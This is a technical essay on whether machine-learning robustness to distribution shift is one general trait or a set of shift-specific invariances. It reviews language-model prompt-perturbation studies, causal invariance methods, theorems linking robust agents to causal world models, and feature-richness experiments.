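A general factor in benchmark scores is not evidence for a general robustness factor, because the benchmarks contain different tasks, while robustness concerns the same task before and after a distribution shift. General capability raises all the scores together, so it is comparable to ImageNet accuracy in the studies of image classifiers.

Suppose that a model's score on the original version of a test is C, and that its score on a changed version k is

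S_k = a_k + b_k C + r_k,

where a_k and b_k describe the trend across models and r_k is the model's effective robustness to change k. If C accounts for 80% of the variance in every S_k, the changed versions will correlate at 0.8 even when all the r_k are unrelated. A factor analysis of the scores S_k would then find one dominant factor although no general robustness existed. A test of the general-trait account needs the correlations between the r_k.

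Subtracting a trend with size or release date doesn't fully remove the effect of capability. In Kearns's data, the number of parameters explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Some of the remaining variation comes from differences in training data and methods, which make some models more capable than others of the same size. The residual correlation of 0.48 could therefore be entirely due to capability.

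### Changes to the prompt

Studies that alter a prompt without changing its meaning provide evidence closer to what the general-trait account requires, because they compare a model's answers to the same questions in different forms. The alterations are small distribution shifts relative to the original benchmark, even if similar text was in the pretraining data.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of robustness is mostly a by-product of being good at the task. They tested nine models on six datasets, using 24 versions of each question that differed in wording, worked examples, random additions or the randomness of the model's output. They measured robustness as the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Average accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in this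 measure. On film reviews, where every model was at least 95% accurate, the share was between 81% and 94%, far higher than it would have been if errors had occurred independently in each version.

They also concluded that different kinds of alteration are largely equivalent, like different sources of the same noise, which would leave little reason to divide robustness into separate invariances. Their evidence is that each setting had only a minor effect on performance, but an alteration that helped half the models and hurt the other half would also have no average effect. The 92.4% figure has a similar weakness because it pools easy and hard datasets, and differences between datasets may account for much of the trend.

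Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model gave consistent answers to 78% of the questions and the smaller one to 56%. The larger model was also much more consistent on a test of general knowledge, where its accuracy was six points higher. A general robustness trait could produce such a difference, but two models are too few to establish that one exists.

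In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models differ in which alterations affect them. They applied seven kinds of alteration to three datasets of factual questions and three of questions about opinions and values, using four model families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). For each question, they measured how often a model gave its most common answer. This share averaged 0.936 when they replaced words with near-synonyms and 0.913 when they paraphrased the instruction, but only 0.407 when they changed the order of the answer options.

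Kamal and colleagues tested whether the effect of each kind of alteration depends on the language model and on the dataset. The interaction between model and kind of alteration had a χ² of 616.7 with 18 degrees of freedom, compared with about 18 expected if there were no interaction. The interaction between dataset and kind of alteration was also large, with a χ² of 587.9 and 30 degrees of freedom. They conclude that robustness is not a single trait of a model.

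The interactions rule out the simplest version of the general-trait account, in which a robust model has the same advantage under every alteration. But a common factor can also produce interactions, because it can affect some tests more than others. Qwen, for example, was generally more stable than the other three models when the answer order changed, while synonyms had little effect on average. This difference in the size of Qwen's advantage counts as an interaction even if Qwen is never the worst model. The evidence against a general trait would be stronger if the models' ranking changed, so that the model most affected by one alteration was among the least affected by another.

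Models do change rank in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which applied four categories of alteration to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The categories are word-level changes, such as typing errors and extra spaces; padding, which adds characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt; additions, such as personas and emotional phrases; and paraphrases, written by GPT-4o. The table gives the average drop in accuracy across the benchmarks, in percentage points, under the most harmful alteration in each category.

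| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
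| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 lost the least from padding and by far the most from paraphrases. Qwen3 8B lost more than 16 points from padding but less than one from additions. The rank correlations between the four columns range from −0.48 to 0.38, with a mean of 0.02. One would expect this if the categories tested separate invariances.

With only eight models, however, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The paraphrase column also gives little basis for ranking the models, because seven of its eight values are below 1.2 points. The correlations among the other three columns are 0.14, 0.24 and 0.29, about as weak as those Taori and colleagues found among image classifiers. The drops don't control for original accuracy either, so a common factor of moderate strength remains possible.

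Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the instability, since two models with almost equal scores can change places after a tiny drop. The rank correlation between original and altered scores was 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or blank lines, when the prompt contained no worked examples. It was 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and spaces around punctuation.

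The effect of model size on robustness depends on the task. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on questions with substituted words. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, larger models tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84). They tended to lose less on the reading test SQuAD and the medical test AMEGA (−0.47 and −0.67). Changes in sentence structure gave the same contrast between MMLU (0.72) and SQuAD (−0.79). The MMLU result may arise partly because small models that already score close to chance have little accuracy to lose.

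*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) adjusts for such differences by comparing how well each model predicts altered text with how well it predicts the original. After this adjustment, the results did not support a consistent ranking of model families by robustness. The ranking of alterations by harm was only partly the same across models and also depended on the measure.

### Errors in the reasoning

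In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a solution to a school mathematics problem, either correct or altered in one of five ways, and asked them to finish it. They used 100 problems for each kind of change. Compared with a correct start, a false calculation lowered accuracy by 18.0 points on average, a change of units by 8.6, a false claim about what the problem's author thinks by 2.8, missing steps by 2.2, and irrelevant extra steps by 0.4.

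Larger models were more robust to all five changes, but robustness rose much faster with size for some changes than for others. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal measured robustness as accuracy with the change divided by accuracy without it. For each tenfold increase in parameters, this ratio rose by 0.194 for false calculations, 0.065 for changed units, 0.031 for missing steps, 0.026 for false claims and 0.006 for extra steps. These figures are approximate because the sizes of several commercial models are guesses. Even small models almost always ignored the extra steps, so larger models had little room to improve there.

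One factor that grows with size could produce all five slopes, and some of the models fit this explanation. Ministral 3B, one of the smallest, lost accuracy under every change, including 58 points from false calculations and 33 from changed units. Across the 13 models, the losses from these two changes have a rank correlation of about 0.67. But two other models have clearly different weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points when the units changed and gained two when it read a false claim about the author's view. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 7 points from the changed units but 17 from the false claim. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a reversal this large, even with only 100 problems per test. The changed-units test is less clear-cut than the others because some questions don't specify the unit for the answer, so a model that keeps the new unit may be marked wrong for a reasonable reply.

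## Why causal theory ties each invariance to a kind of shift

Test scores can show whether robustness to one shift goes with robustness to another, but not why. Causal theorists look for the reason in the process that produces the data. A distribution shift changes only some parts of that process, and a model keeps its accuracy if it relies only on relations that the shift doesn't change. Because different shifts change different parts, the theory seems to support the bundle account.

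### Causal graphs and invariant predictors

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, draw one for a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. Part of the graph is

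asthma → intensive care → death.

The model was meant to help decide whom to admit. People with asthma who are still at home don't get the intensive care that their asthma would prompt in hospital, so the model would dangerously underestimate their risk.

If the records had included intensive care, a model could have predicted death from pneumonia, asthma and intensive care together. The relation between those three variables and death stays the same when a hospital changes its admission policy. An invariant predictor in the causal sense is one whose features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. In symbols, if Φ(X) stands for the features that a model computes from an input X, and Y for the label, then the average label among inputs with the same features,

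E[Y | Φ(X) = h],

must be equal in all environments where the feature value h occurs.

A numerical example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, shows how ordinary training can miss such a predictor. One variable, X₁, causes the label, and the label causes another variable, X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

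Only σ² differs between environments. For a prediction from X₁ alone, the best coefficient is always 1. For a prediction from both variables, the best coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. In training environments with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the best coefficients for X₂ are 0.91 and 0.95, because X₂ is almost a copy of the label. When σ² = 0.1, the best coefficient for X₂ is only 0.09. If something sets X₂ to a million regardless of the label, a predictor that uses X₂ fails completely, while the prediction from X₁ alone is unaffected.

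### Methods for finding an invariant predictor

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents invariant causal prediction, a method that uses invariance to search for causes. The method takes data from several environments and tests every subset of the measured variables. A subset passes if a regression of the label on its variables has the same coefficients and the same error distribution in all environments, within statistical error. The full set of direct causes passes as long as no environment interferes with the label itself. Other subsets may pass too, so the method reports only the variables that all passing subsets share. In data from gene-deletion experiments, for example, one gene's activity varied more after the deletions than in undisturbed cells. A second gene passed as a subset on its own, because accounting for its activity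 left no significant difference between the two groups of cells.

Single pixels don't cause labels, so a search over input variables is of little use for images. Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, instead trains a network to compute features for which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. The practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

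where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and Φ is now the network's output. The second term measures how quickly the loss in an environment would change if someone rescaled the output slightly. If rescaling would help in one environment, the output relates to the label differently there, and λ sets the penalty for this.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on handwritten digits, labelled by whether they were 5 or higher. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier based on shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured each digit red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Accuracy in the test environment was 17.1% after ordinary training and 66.9% after invariant risk minimization.

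They also link invariance to causes more generally. Suppose the environments include every intervention that keeps the graph free of loops, leaves the label's average value given its causes unchanged, and keeps the label's noise within bounds. Then a predictor is invariant across all these environments if and only if it uses just the label's direct causes.

### Which arrows can change

Across a narrower range of environments, other predictors can also be invariant, depending on which arrows in the causal graph can change. Subbaswamy and colleagues call an arrow unstable if the effect it represents may differ between environments. They proved that a prediction of Y from a set of variables is stable if the process that generates Y doesn't change and no open path (one that carries a statistical association) from those variables to Y contains an unstable arrow.

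In the pneumonia example, the arrow from asthma to intensive care is unstable because hospitals have different admission policies. If a model's inputs include whether a patient received intensive care, its predictions don't depend on that arrow, so they are stable. If hospitals instead had the same admission policy but differed in how well their intensive care works, the arrow from intensive care to death would be unstable, and the same model would fail.

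So two test sets that look different can require the same invariance if they change the same arrow in the causal graph, while test sets that change different arrows may require different predictors. This would produce clusters of correlated scores like those among image classifiers. But a predictor that is stable when several arrows change is also stable when only one of them does, so a model can be robust to several shifts for a single reason.

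Protecting a model against an unstable arrow can mean losing a lot of information. In another of Subbaswamy and colleagues' examples, a model diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays whose markings, orientation and colouring depend on the hospital department. If departments change their style and the data don't record the department, the only stable prediction available through ordinary conditioning is the overall rate of pneumonia, which doesn't use the X-ray at all. Two other operations keep more information. An intervention removes every arrow into a variable, as if someone outside the process had set the style, and a counterfactual calculation can remove a single arrow. However, the training data aren't always enough to estimate either one.

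Stable predictors can also do worse on a typical shift. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on one season and testing on the other three. A model that used only the stable variables, humidity and wind speed, had an average squared error of 58 in the new seasons, compared with 51 for a model that used all the variables. But the full model's errors varied more, with a range of 105 compared with 35 for the stable model. Which model is more robust depends on whether one cares about the average shift or the worst one.

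Using all the stable information doesn't always minimize worst-case error. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the label affects an unstable variable, and both affect a stable one. A predictor that ignores the stable variable can then have a lower worst-case error than one that uses it. They prove that using the whole stable set is best if the label does not directly affect any variable downstream of its unstable effects.

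### Protection along the directions seen in training

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, introduced for linear models, makes the dependence on training environments explicit. The anchor A records a source of variation in the training data, such as the experimental batch. P_A stands for the part of a quantity that a linear function of A can predict, and Id − P_A for the rest. The method chooses coefficients b to minimise

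E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²].

If A is the batch, the second term is large when the model's predictions are too high on average in some batches and too low in others. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and a larger γ puts more weight on these differences between batches.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that this objective equals the worst expected squared error over a particular set of shifts. A shift v, which adds a fixed amount to each variable, belongs to the set if

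vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ,

where M describes how the anchor moves each variable in the training data, and ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. Raising γ extends the protection to larger shifts, but only in directions in which the anchor already moves the variables. If the training batches differ only in one direction, no value of γ gives a guarantee against shifts in another.

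One of their examples has a hidden variable H that affects both X and the label:

- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

Here A is −1 or 1, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, least squares gives 1.67, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. If a constant t replaces A in the equation for X, the expected squared errors are 5 for the causal coefficient, 3.22 + 0.44t² for least squares and 4.02 + 0.08t² for anchor regression. Least squares is best at t = 0. At t = 3, anchor regression is best, with an error of 4.8, compared with 5.0 for the causal coefficient and 7.2 for least squares. At t = 5, the causal coefficient is best.

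However, even a predictor based on a true causal effect can have an invariance that helps under one kind of shift but not another. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable H instead of X, the causal coefficient did worse than least squares and anchor regression at every strength of shift. The causal coefficient does not use the information X carries about H, which is useful when H is what changes.

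### Four kinds of spurious attribute

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) gives the most direct argument for separate invariances. It assumes that an image depends on unobserved causal features, which determine the label apart from noise, and on spurious attributes such as colour or background. Many training methods add an independence constraint, a penalty on features that are statistically related to an attribute or to the environment. Kaur and colleagues found that the causal features satisfy different independence constraints depending on why the attribute and the label are related.

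They derived the constraints with d-separation, a set of rules for reading independence from a causal graph. An association passes along a chain, a → b → c, but disappears among cases with the same value of b. Where two arrows meet, a → b ← c, a and c are independent overall but become related among cases with the same value of b. For example, if either of two unrelated illnesses can cause a fever, feverish patients without the first illness are more likely to have the second.

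Colour in the digits experiment is what Kaur and colleagues call a causal attribute, because the label determines it. Two paths connect the digit's shape to its colour:

- shape → label → colour
- shape → image ← colour

The path between shape and colour through the image carries no association, because two arrows meet there. The path through the label is an open chain, so shape and colour are related in the dataset as a whole. Among images with the same label, that chain is closed, and shape and colour are independent. A model's features should therefore be independent of colour among images with the same label. Requiring independence over the whole dataset would penalise a model for using shape.

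A confounded attribute shares a cause with the label. In satellite images, the region can be confounded, because some regions are over-represented for some labels where data were easier to collect. The path is now

causal features → label ← common cause → attribute.

Arrows from the causal features and the common cause meet at the label, so the causal features and the attribute are independent over the whole dataset, but not among examples with the same label. Suppose one causal feature and the common cause are independent 0-or-1 coin flips. The label is 1 if either of them is 1, and the attribute copies the common cause. Over the whole dataset, the attribute is 1 half the time, whatever the value of the causal feature. Among examples with label 1, the attribute is 1 half the time when the causal feature is 1, and always when the causal feature is 0. A constraint that compares examples with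 the same label would therefore penalise a model for using the true cause.

The table gives the results for all four types.

| Type of attribute | Relation to the label | Independent of the causal features overall? | Independent among examples with the same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | The label affects the attribute | No | Yes |
| Confounded | Both have a common cause | Yes | No |
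| Selected | Both affect which examples enter the dataset | No | Yes |

These answers assume that the causal features have the same distribution in every environment. If they don't, the comparisons have to be made within each environment.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that no single independence constraint is valid for all four types. They also argue that a predictor's loss stays the same when the relation between attribute and label changes only if the predictor satisfies every constraint that the causal features satisfy. A predictor that violates one depends on the attribute, so its loss will differ between some pair of distributions. So for any training rule with one fixed constraint, there is a dataset on which the rule cannot produce a predictor with constant loss.

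As predicted, on three artificial datasets the constraint that compares examples with the same label worked better for causal and selected attributes, while the constraint that ignores the label worked better for the confounded attribute.

### Coloured and rotated digits

Kaur and colleagues then combined two shifts in one image dataset. They used nearly the same coloured-digit set-up as Arjovsky and colleagues, and rotated the digits by 15° in one training environment, 60° in the other, and 90° in the test environment. Rotation is an independent attribute because it is unrelated to the label. The table gives accuracy in the test environment for each shift alone and for both together. The last row is their own method, which chooses a constraint for each attribute according to its type.

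| Training method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Features independent of the environment | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| The same, among images with the same label | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| Constraints matched to each attribute | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

Invariant risk minimization raised accuracy on the colour shift by 19 points, to 50.0%, and left accuracy on rotation almost unchanged, as one would expect if the two shifts tested separate invariances. But random guessing between two labels also achieves 50.0%. The method stopped the model from relying on colour in the harmful way, but there is no sign that the model learned to use shape instead. Arjovsky and colleagues reached 66.9% on a colour shift of the same kind, so the low accuracy may be due more to tuning than to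 the method's principle.

In the rotation results, all 16 methods that Kaur and colleagues tested, including ordinary training, scored between 60.6% and 62.5%, so no constraint made much difference.

The experiment also does not test the theorem's central conflict. Colour is a causal attribute and rotation an independent one, but the table of constraints shows that independence among examples with the same label is valid for both, so a single constraint could in principle have handled the two shifts. The method in the third row did badly on colour for a different reason. About half the digits are red in every environment, so a model that uses only colour has features that are independent of the environment, and it satisfies the method's constraint but still fails.

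The matched constraints also drew on more information. On the digits, Kaur and colleagues' method received the colour of each training image, while the others received just the image and its environment. All the methods used validation data from the test environment for tuning, which would not be available for an unforeseen shift.

A second dataset, of toy photographs in which the lighting is related to the type of toy, shows the effect of lighting labels separately from the effect of the constraint. Ordinary training reached 65.5% accuracy under a change of lighting. Using the lighting labels with a constraint that ignores the type of toy gave 72.7%, higher than any method without those labels. Comparing only toys of the same type raised accuracy to 79.7%, and also comparing them within each environment raised it to 85.4%. An invalid constraint therefore still helped, but a valid one helped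 much more. The invalid constraints were also fragile, and accuracy dropped below 40% when Kaur and colleagues increased the weight on one of them.

### From different constraints to separate traits

The theorem limits training rules that use one fixed constraint. Robustness is a property of the trained predictor, so it could still be one general trait even if each kind of shift needs its own training constraint. Kaur and colleagues derived all of their constraints from what the causal features satisfy, so a predictor that used only those features would satisfy the valid constraints for all four types of shift at once. Its robustness to colour, background, region and rotation would come from one property, reliance on the causes of the label, and the differing constraints would be four ways of checking for that property.

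The theorem may also apply more narrowly than its wording suggests. Kaur and colleagues include the condition behind invariant risk minimization, that the label relates to the features in the same way in every environment, among the fixed constraints that must fail in some cases. But they also assume that the relation between the causal features and the label never changes, so the causal features meet this condition for all four types of attribute. The conflict therefore seems to affect only constraints on how features relate to attributes.

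Which constraint is valid also depends on whether the causal features affect the label or the label affects them. Kaur and colleagues' main graph has the features affecting the label. In an appendix they reverse this arrow, and then one constraint, independence among examples with the same label and environment, is valid for every type of attribute. The right direction for images is debatable, and Arjovsky and colleagues present both views in a dialogue at the end of their paper. A person who writes a digit starts with the number in mind, so the label comes before the pixels, but a person who labels photographs looks at the pixels first.

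### Whether a model can find the causes

Defenders of the bundle account can reply that training data rarely single out the ideal predictor, one based only on causes. Kaur and colleagues accept that the causal features are not identifiable in their setting, so different sets of features can fit the data equally well. Their constraints are necessary but not sufficient for constant loss, and a model that satisfies them may still use a spurious attribute that nobody recorded.

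The same problem appears in invariant causal prediction. If all the environments have the same distribution and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every subset of variables passes the invariance test. No variable is in all of these subsets, so the method identifies no causes. This avoids false discoveries, but a model that has to make predictions must use some features.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied the case where the observed data are a linear mixture of invariant features and features whose relation to the label varies between environments. They showed that even with unlimited data from each environment, invariant risk minimization finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more environments than varying features. With too few environments, the solution relies partly on varying features, and some predictors that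 use only varying features have a lower training loss than the invariant one.

The results are worse without the assumption of linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that almost minimises the practical objective and behaves nearly identically to the best invariant predictor on the training data. No test on the training environments would reveal the difference. In environments far enough from these, the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and its accuracy is close to zero where the spurious correlations reverse. This proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't establish that training would produce it.

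Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that invariant risk minimization failed in a much simpler setting. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The shape bit disagreed with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit disagreed 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The truly invariant predictor had a loss of 0.18 in every environment. In the test environment, ordinary training had a loss of 0.28, and the version of invariant risk minimization with a linear final classifier had a loss of 0.38. All three gave the same yes-or-no answers, so they differed in confidence, not accuracy.

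The linear version fails because it checks only whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss, and predictors that use colour can pass that check. Kamath and colleagues proved that such failures can persist even with infinitely many training environments. The ideal version of the method would have succeeded in this example. But Kamath and colleagues also showed that a few environments are generally not enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across a broader class of environments, unless those few meet further conditions.

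These results make shift-specific robustness likely for a model trained on a few similar environments. Training discourages reliance on a spurious attribute only if the attribute's relation to the label varies across those environments, so the model may stop depending on colour but still depend on background. Non-identifiability means that the data cannot guarantee that a model relies on causes, though a given model may still mostly do so. In the linear theory of Arjovsky and colleagues, each sufficiently different environment removes one more degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions, which is one way varied training data could teach many invariances at once. There is also a theorem in the opposite direction, that robust agents learn causal models.

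## How one property could protect against many shifts

If robustness is one general trait, models must differ in some property that helps under many shifts. Two plausible candidates are a causal model of the process that generates the data and feature richness, which means that a model has more label-relevant features than it needs to fit the training data.

### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Classification is a special case in which the decision is the predicted label and utility is higher when the label is right. The environment is a causal graph with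 a table for each variable, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes.

The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value. For example, an intervention might fix the variable at a constant, move an object by a set distance, or swap yes and no. A mixture applies several interventions with given probabilities and can represent random noise. An agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible under the same shift.

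Richens and Everitt proved three results:

- If an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the whole causal graph upstream of the utility, including all the probabilities.
- If its regret is never more than δ, its choices determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.
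- Conversely, a causal model with small errors is enough to work out decisions whose regret grows in proportion to those errors.

The first two results have exceptions only under exact numerical coincidences, such as when one variable changes the spread of another without ever changing the expected utility.

### How an agent's choices reveal the model

The proof works by gradually varying the shift to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. In a small example adapted from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), two variables, X and Y, are each 0 or 1, and the agent sees neither. The agent gets a utility of 1 if its decision equals Y and 0 otherwise. When X is 0, Y is 0 with probability 0.7. An observer knows the utility rule but not this probability.

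The observer tells the agent that an intervention will set X to 0 with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to 1. If Y is 0 with probability 0.7 when X is set to 0, the overall probability that Y is 0 is 0.7q. An optimal agent chooses 1 when q is small and switches to 0 when 0.7q passes one half, at q = 5/7. The observer doesn't know the 0.7, but can find the switching point by trying many values of q and then calculate the probability as 0.5/q. Repeating this with X set to 1, the observer finds that Y is 0 with probability 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, X must affect Y.

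For longer causal chains, the proof works backwards from the utility and uses the tables already recovered to find the next one upstream. The agent's choices therefore reveal relations even between variables it never observes.

The observer's estimate of the probability is less exact when the agent is imperfect. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the estimate could be anything from 0.67 to 0.74.

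### The assumptions behind the theorems

The agent must have low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, including unobserved ones. With fewer shifts, an observer learns much less from the agent's choices. If the observer in the example could test only q = 0, 0.5 and 1, they would know only that the switch lies between 0.5 and 1. The unknown probability could then also be anything from 0.5 to 1, and the observer would learn nothing about what happens when X is 1. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

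Similarly, many different models of the environment could produce the same robust behaviour on five benchmarks, and some of them would fail on a sixth. The theorems therefore support a general trait only when a model is robust to nearly every shift.

Another assumption is that no single decision rule is best under every shift, because the proof depends on the agent changing its decisions. The usual ImageNet shifts may never require that. A picture of a cow should be labelled "cow" whether it is a photograph or a sketch, so one fixed classifier could in principle be right on all the test sets, and its behaviour would then reveal little about causes.

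Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment, and can take its effects into account. An image classifier normally receives only the image. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent with low regret under unknown shifts must also have learned a causal model, because it could achieve low regret under known shifts by ignoring the extra information. But low regret may be impossible without that information, because two shifts can require different decisions on the same input. The result that a causal model is sufficient for low regret also depends on knowing the shift.

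Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied agents that have to infer the shift from their own experience. Suppose two environments call for different actions in the same state, and every near-optimal agent has a reasonable chance of reaching that state. Yamin and colleagues proved that if an agent is close enough to optimal in both environments, its memory contents in that state must be distributed differently in each. This doesn't mean its memory holds a full model of either environment. To recover how actions change the environment, they also had to assume that the memory contains enough information to predict the agent's success on a set of extra test goals.

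A causal model can still be useful when the shift is unknown. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe an agent that assigns a probability to every combination of current state and possible shift, updates these probabilities after each observation, and uses them to plan. They proved that the agent's value function keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods for partly observed environments rely on.

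The original theorems also require that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment variables on which the utility depends. This is true of most classification tasks but not of a robot that moves objects. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that agents that adapt to shifts must learn a causal model even when their decisions do affect those variables.

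A related theorem replaces many shifts with many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals and whose success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the agent's choices determine P with an error of at most

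√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model, because even their optimal choices give no useful bounds on P. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment.

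Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the worst-case bound on regret with an average over a set of tasks, which is closer to how people measure performance in practice. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Likewise, success on a benchmark requires only the distinctions it tests.

These theorems concern the information in an agent's behaviour, not how the agent stores it. A huge list of the right decisions for every shift would count as a causal model, even if each entry were separate from the rest. An ordinary causal model also has separate parts, one table for each variable. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' pneumonia example, an agent could have an accurate table for how intensive care affects death and a poor one for how asthma affects admission. It would cope with some changes in hospital practice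 and fail under others. A causal model becomes a single source of robustness only when all the relevant tables are accurate.

### Why training leaves out useful features

Feature richness is a less demanding candidate, because a model can have rich features without representing what causes what. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2023) defines richness using the lowest loss a linear classifier can reach with a given set of features. Features added to the set contribute new information if they lower this loss and are redundant if they don't.

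Whether a feature is redundant depends on the data. In photographs, an animal's shape and the texture of its coat may each be enough to identify it, so a network that already uses texture gains nothing by also using shape. In line drawings, the texture is gone and shape becomes essential. Two networks that carry equivalent information about the training data can therefore differ greatly in what they capture about shifted data.

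Ordinary training does little to encourage redundant features. With the usual logistic loss, each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the average, over the examples, of the prediction error times the feature's value. Once a network classifies the training images confidently by texture, the errors are close to zero, so further training barely increases its use of shape. Zhang and Bottou argue that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also tends to destroy features that appear redundant.

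They illustrated this by training a network on CIFAR-10 and then using its features, with a new linear classifier, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they trained the network on CIFAR-100 and used its features on CIFAR-10, weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.4% to 76.8% and lowered it on CIFAR-10 only from 78.9% to 75.9%.

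Redundant features could protect a model against many shifts. Suppose that a shift disables each feature with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A model with one feature fails 30% of the time, but a model with three fails only 2.7% of the time if it can fall back on whichever features still work. If all three depend on texture, one shift can disable them together, and the risk of failure is still 30%.

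### Combining separately trained networks

If each training run finds only some of the useful features, several runs together should find more. Zhang and Bottou tested this by training copies of the same network on ImageNet with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which determine details such as the starting weights. They then joined the copies' features and trained a linear classifier on them for each new task. The table gives the accuracies, including those for iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs.

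| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard network | 23.5 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 92.1% |
| Four networks, trained together | 94 | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% | 90.6% |
| Four networks, trained separately | 94 | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 93.1% |
| Ten networks, trained separately | 235 | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |

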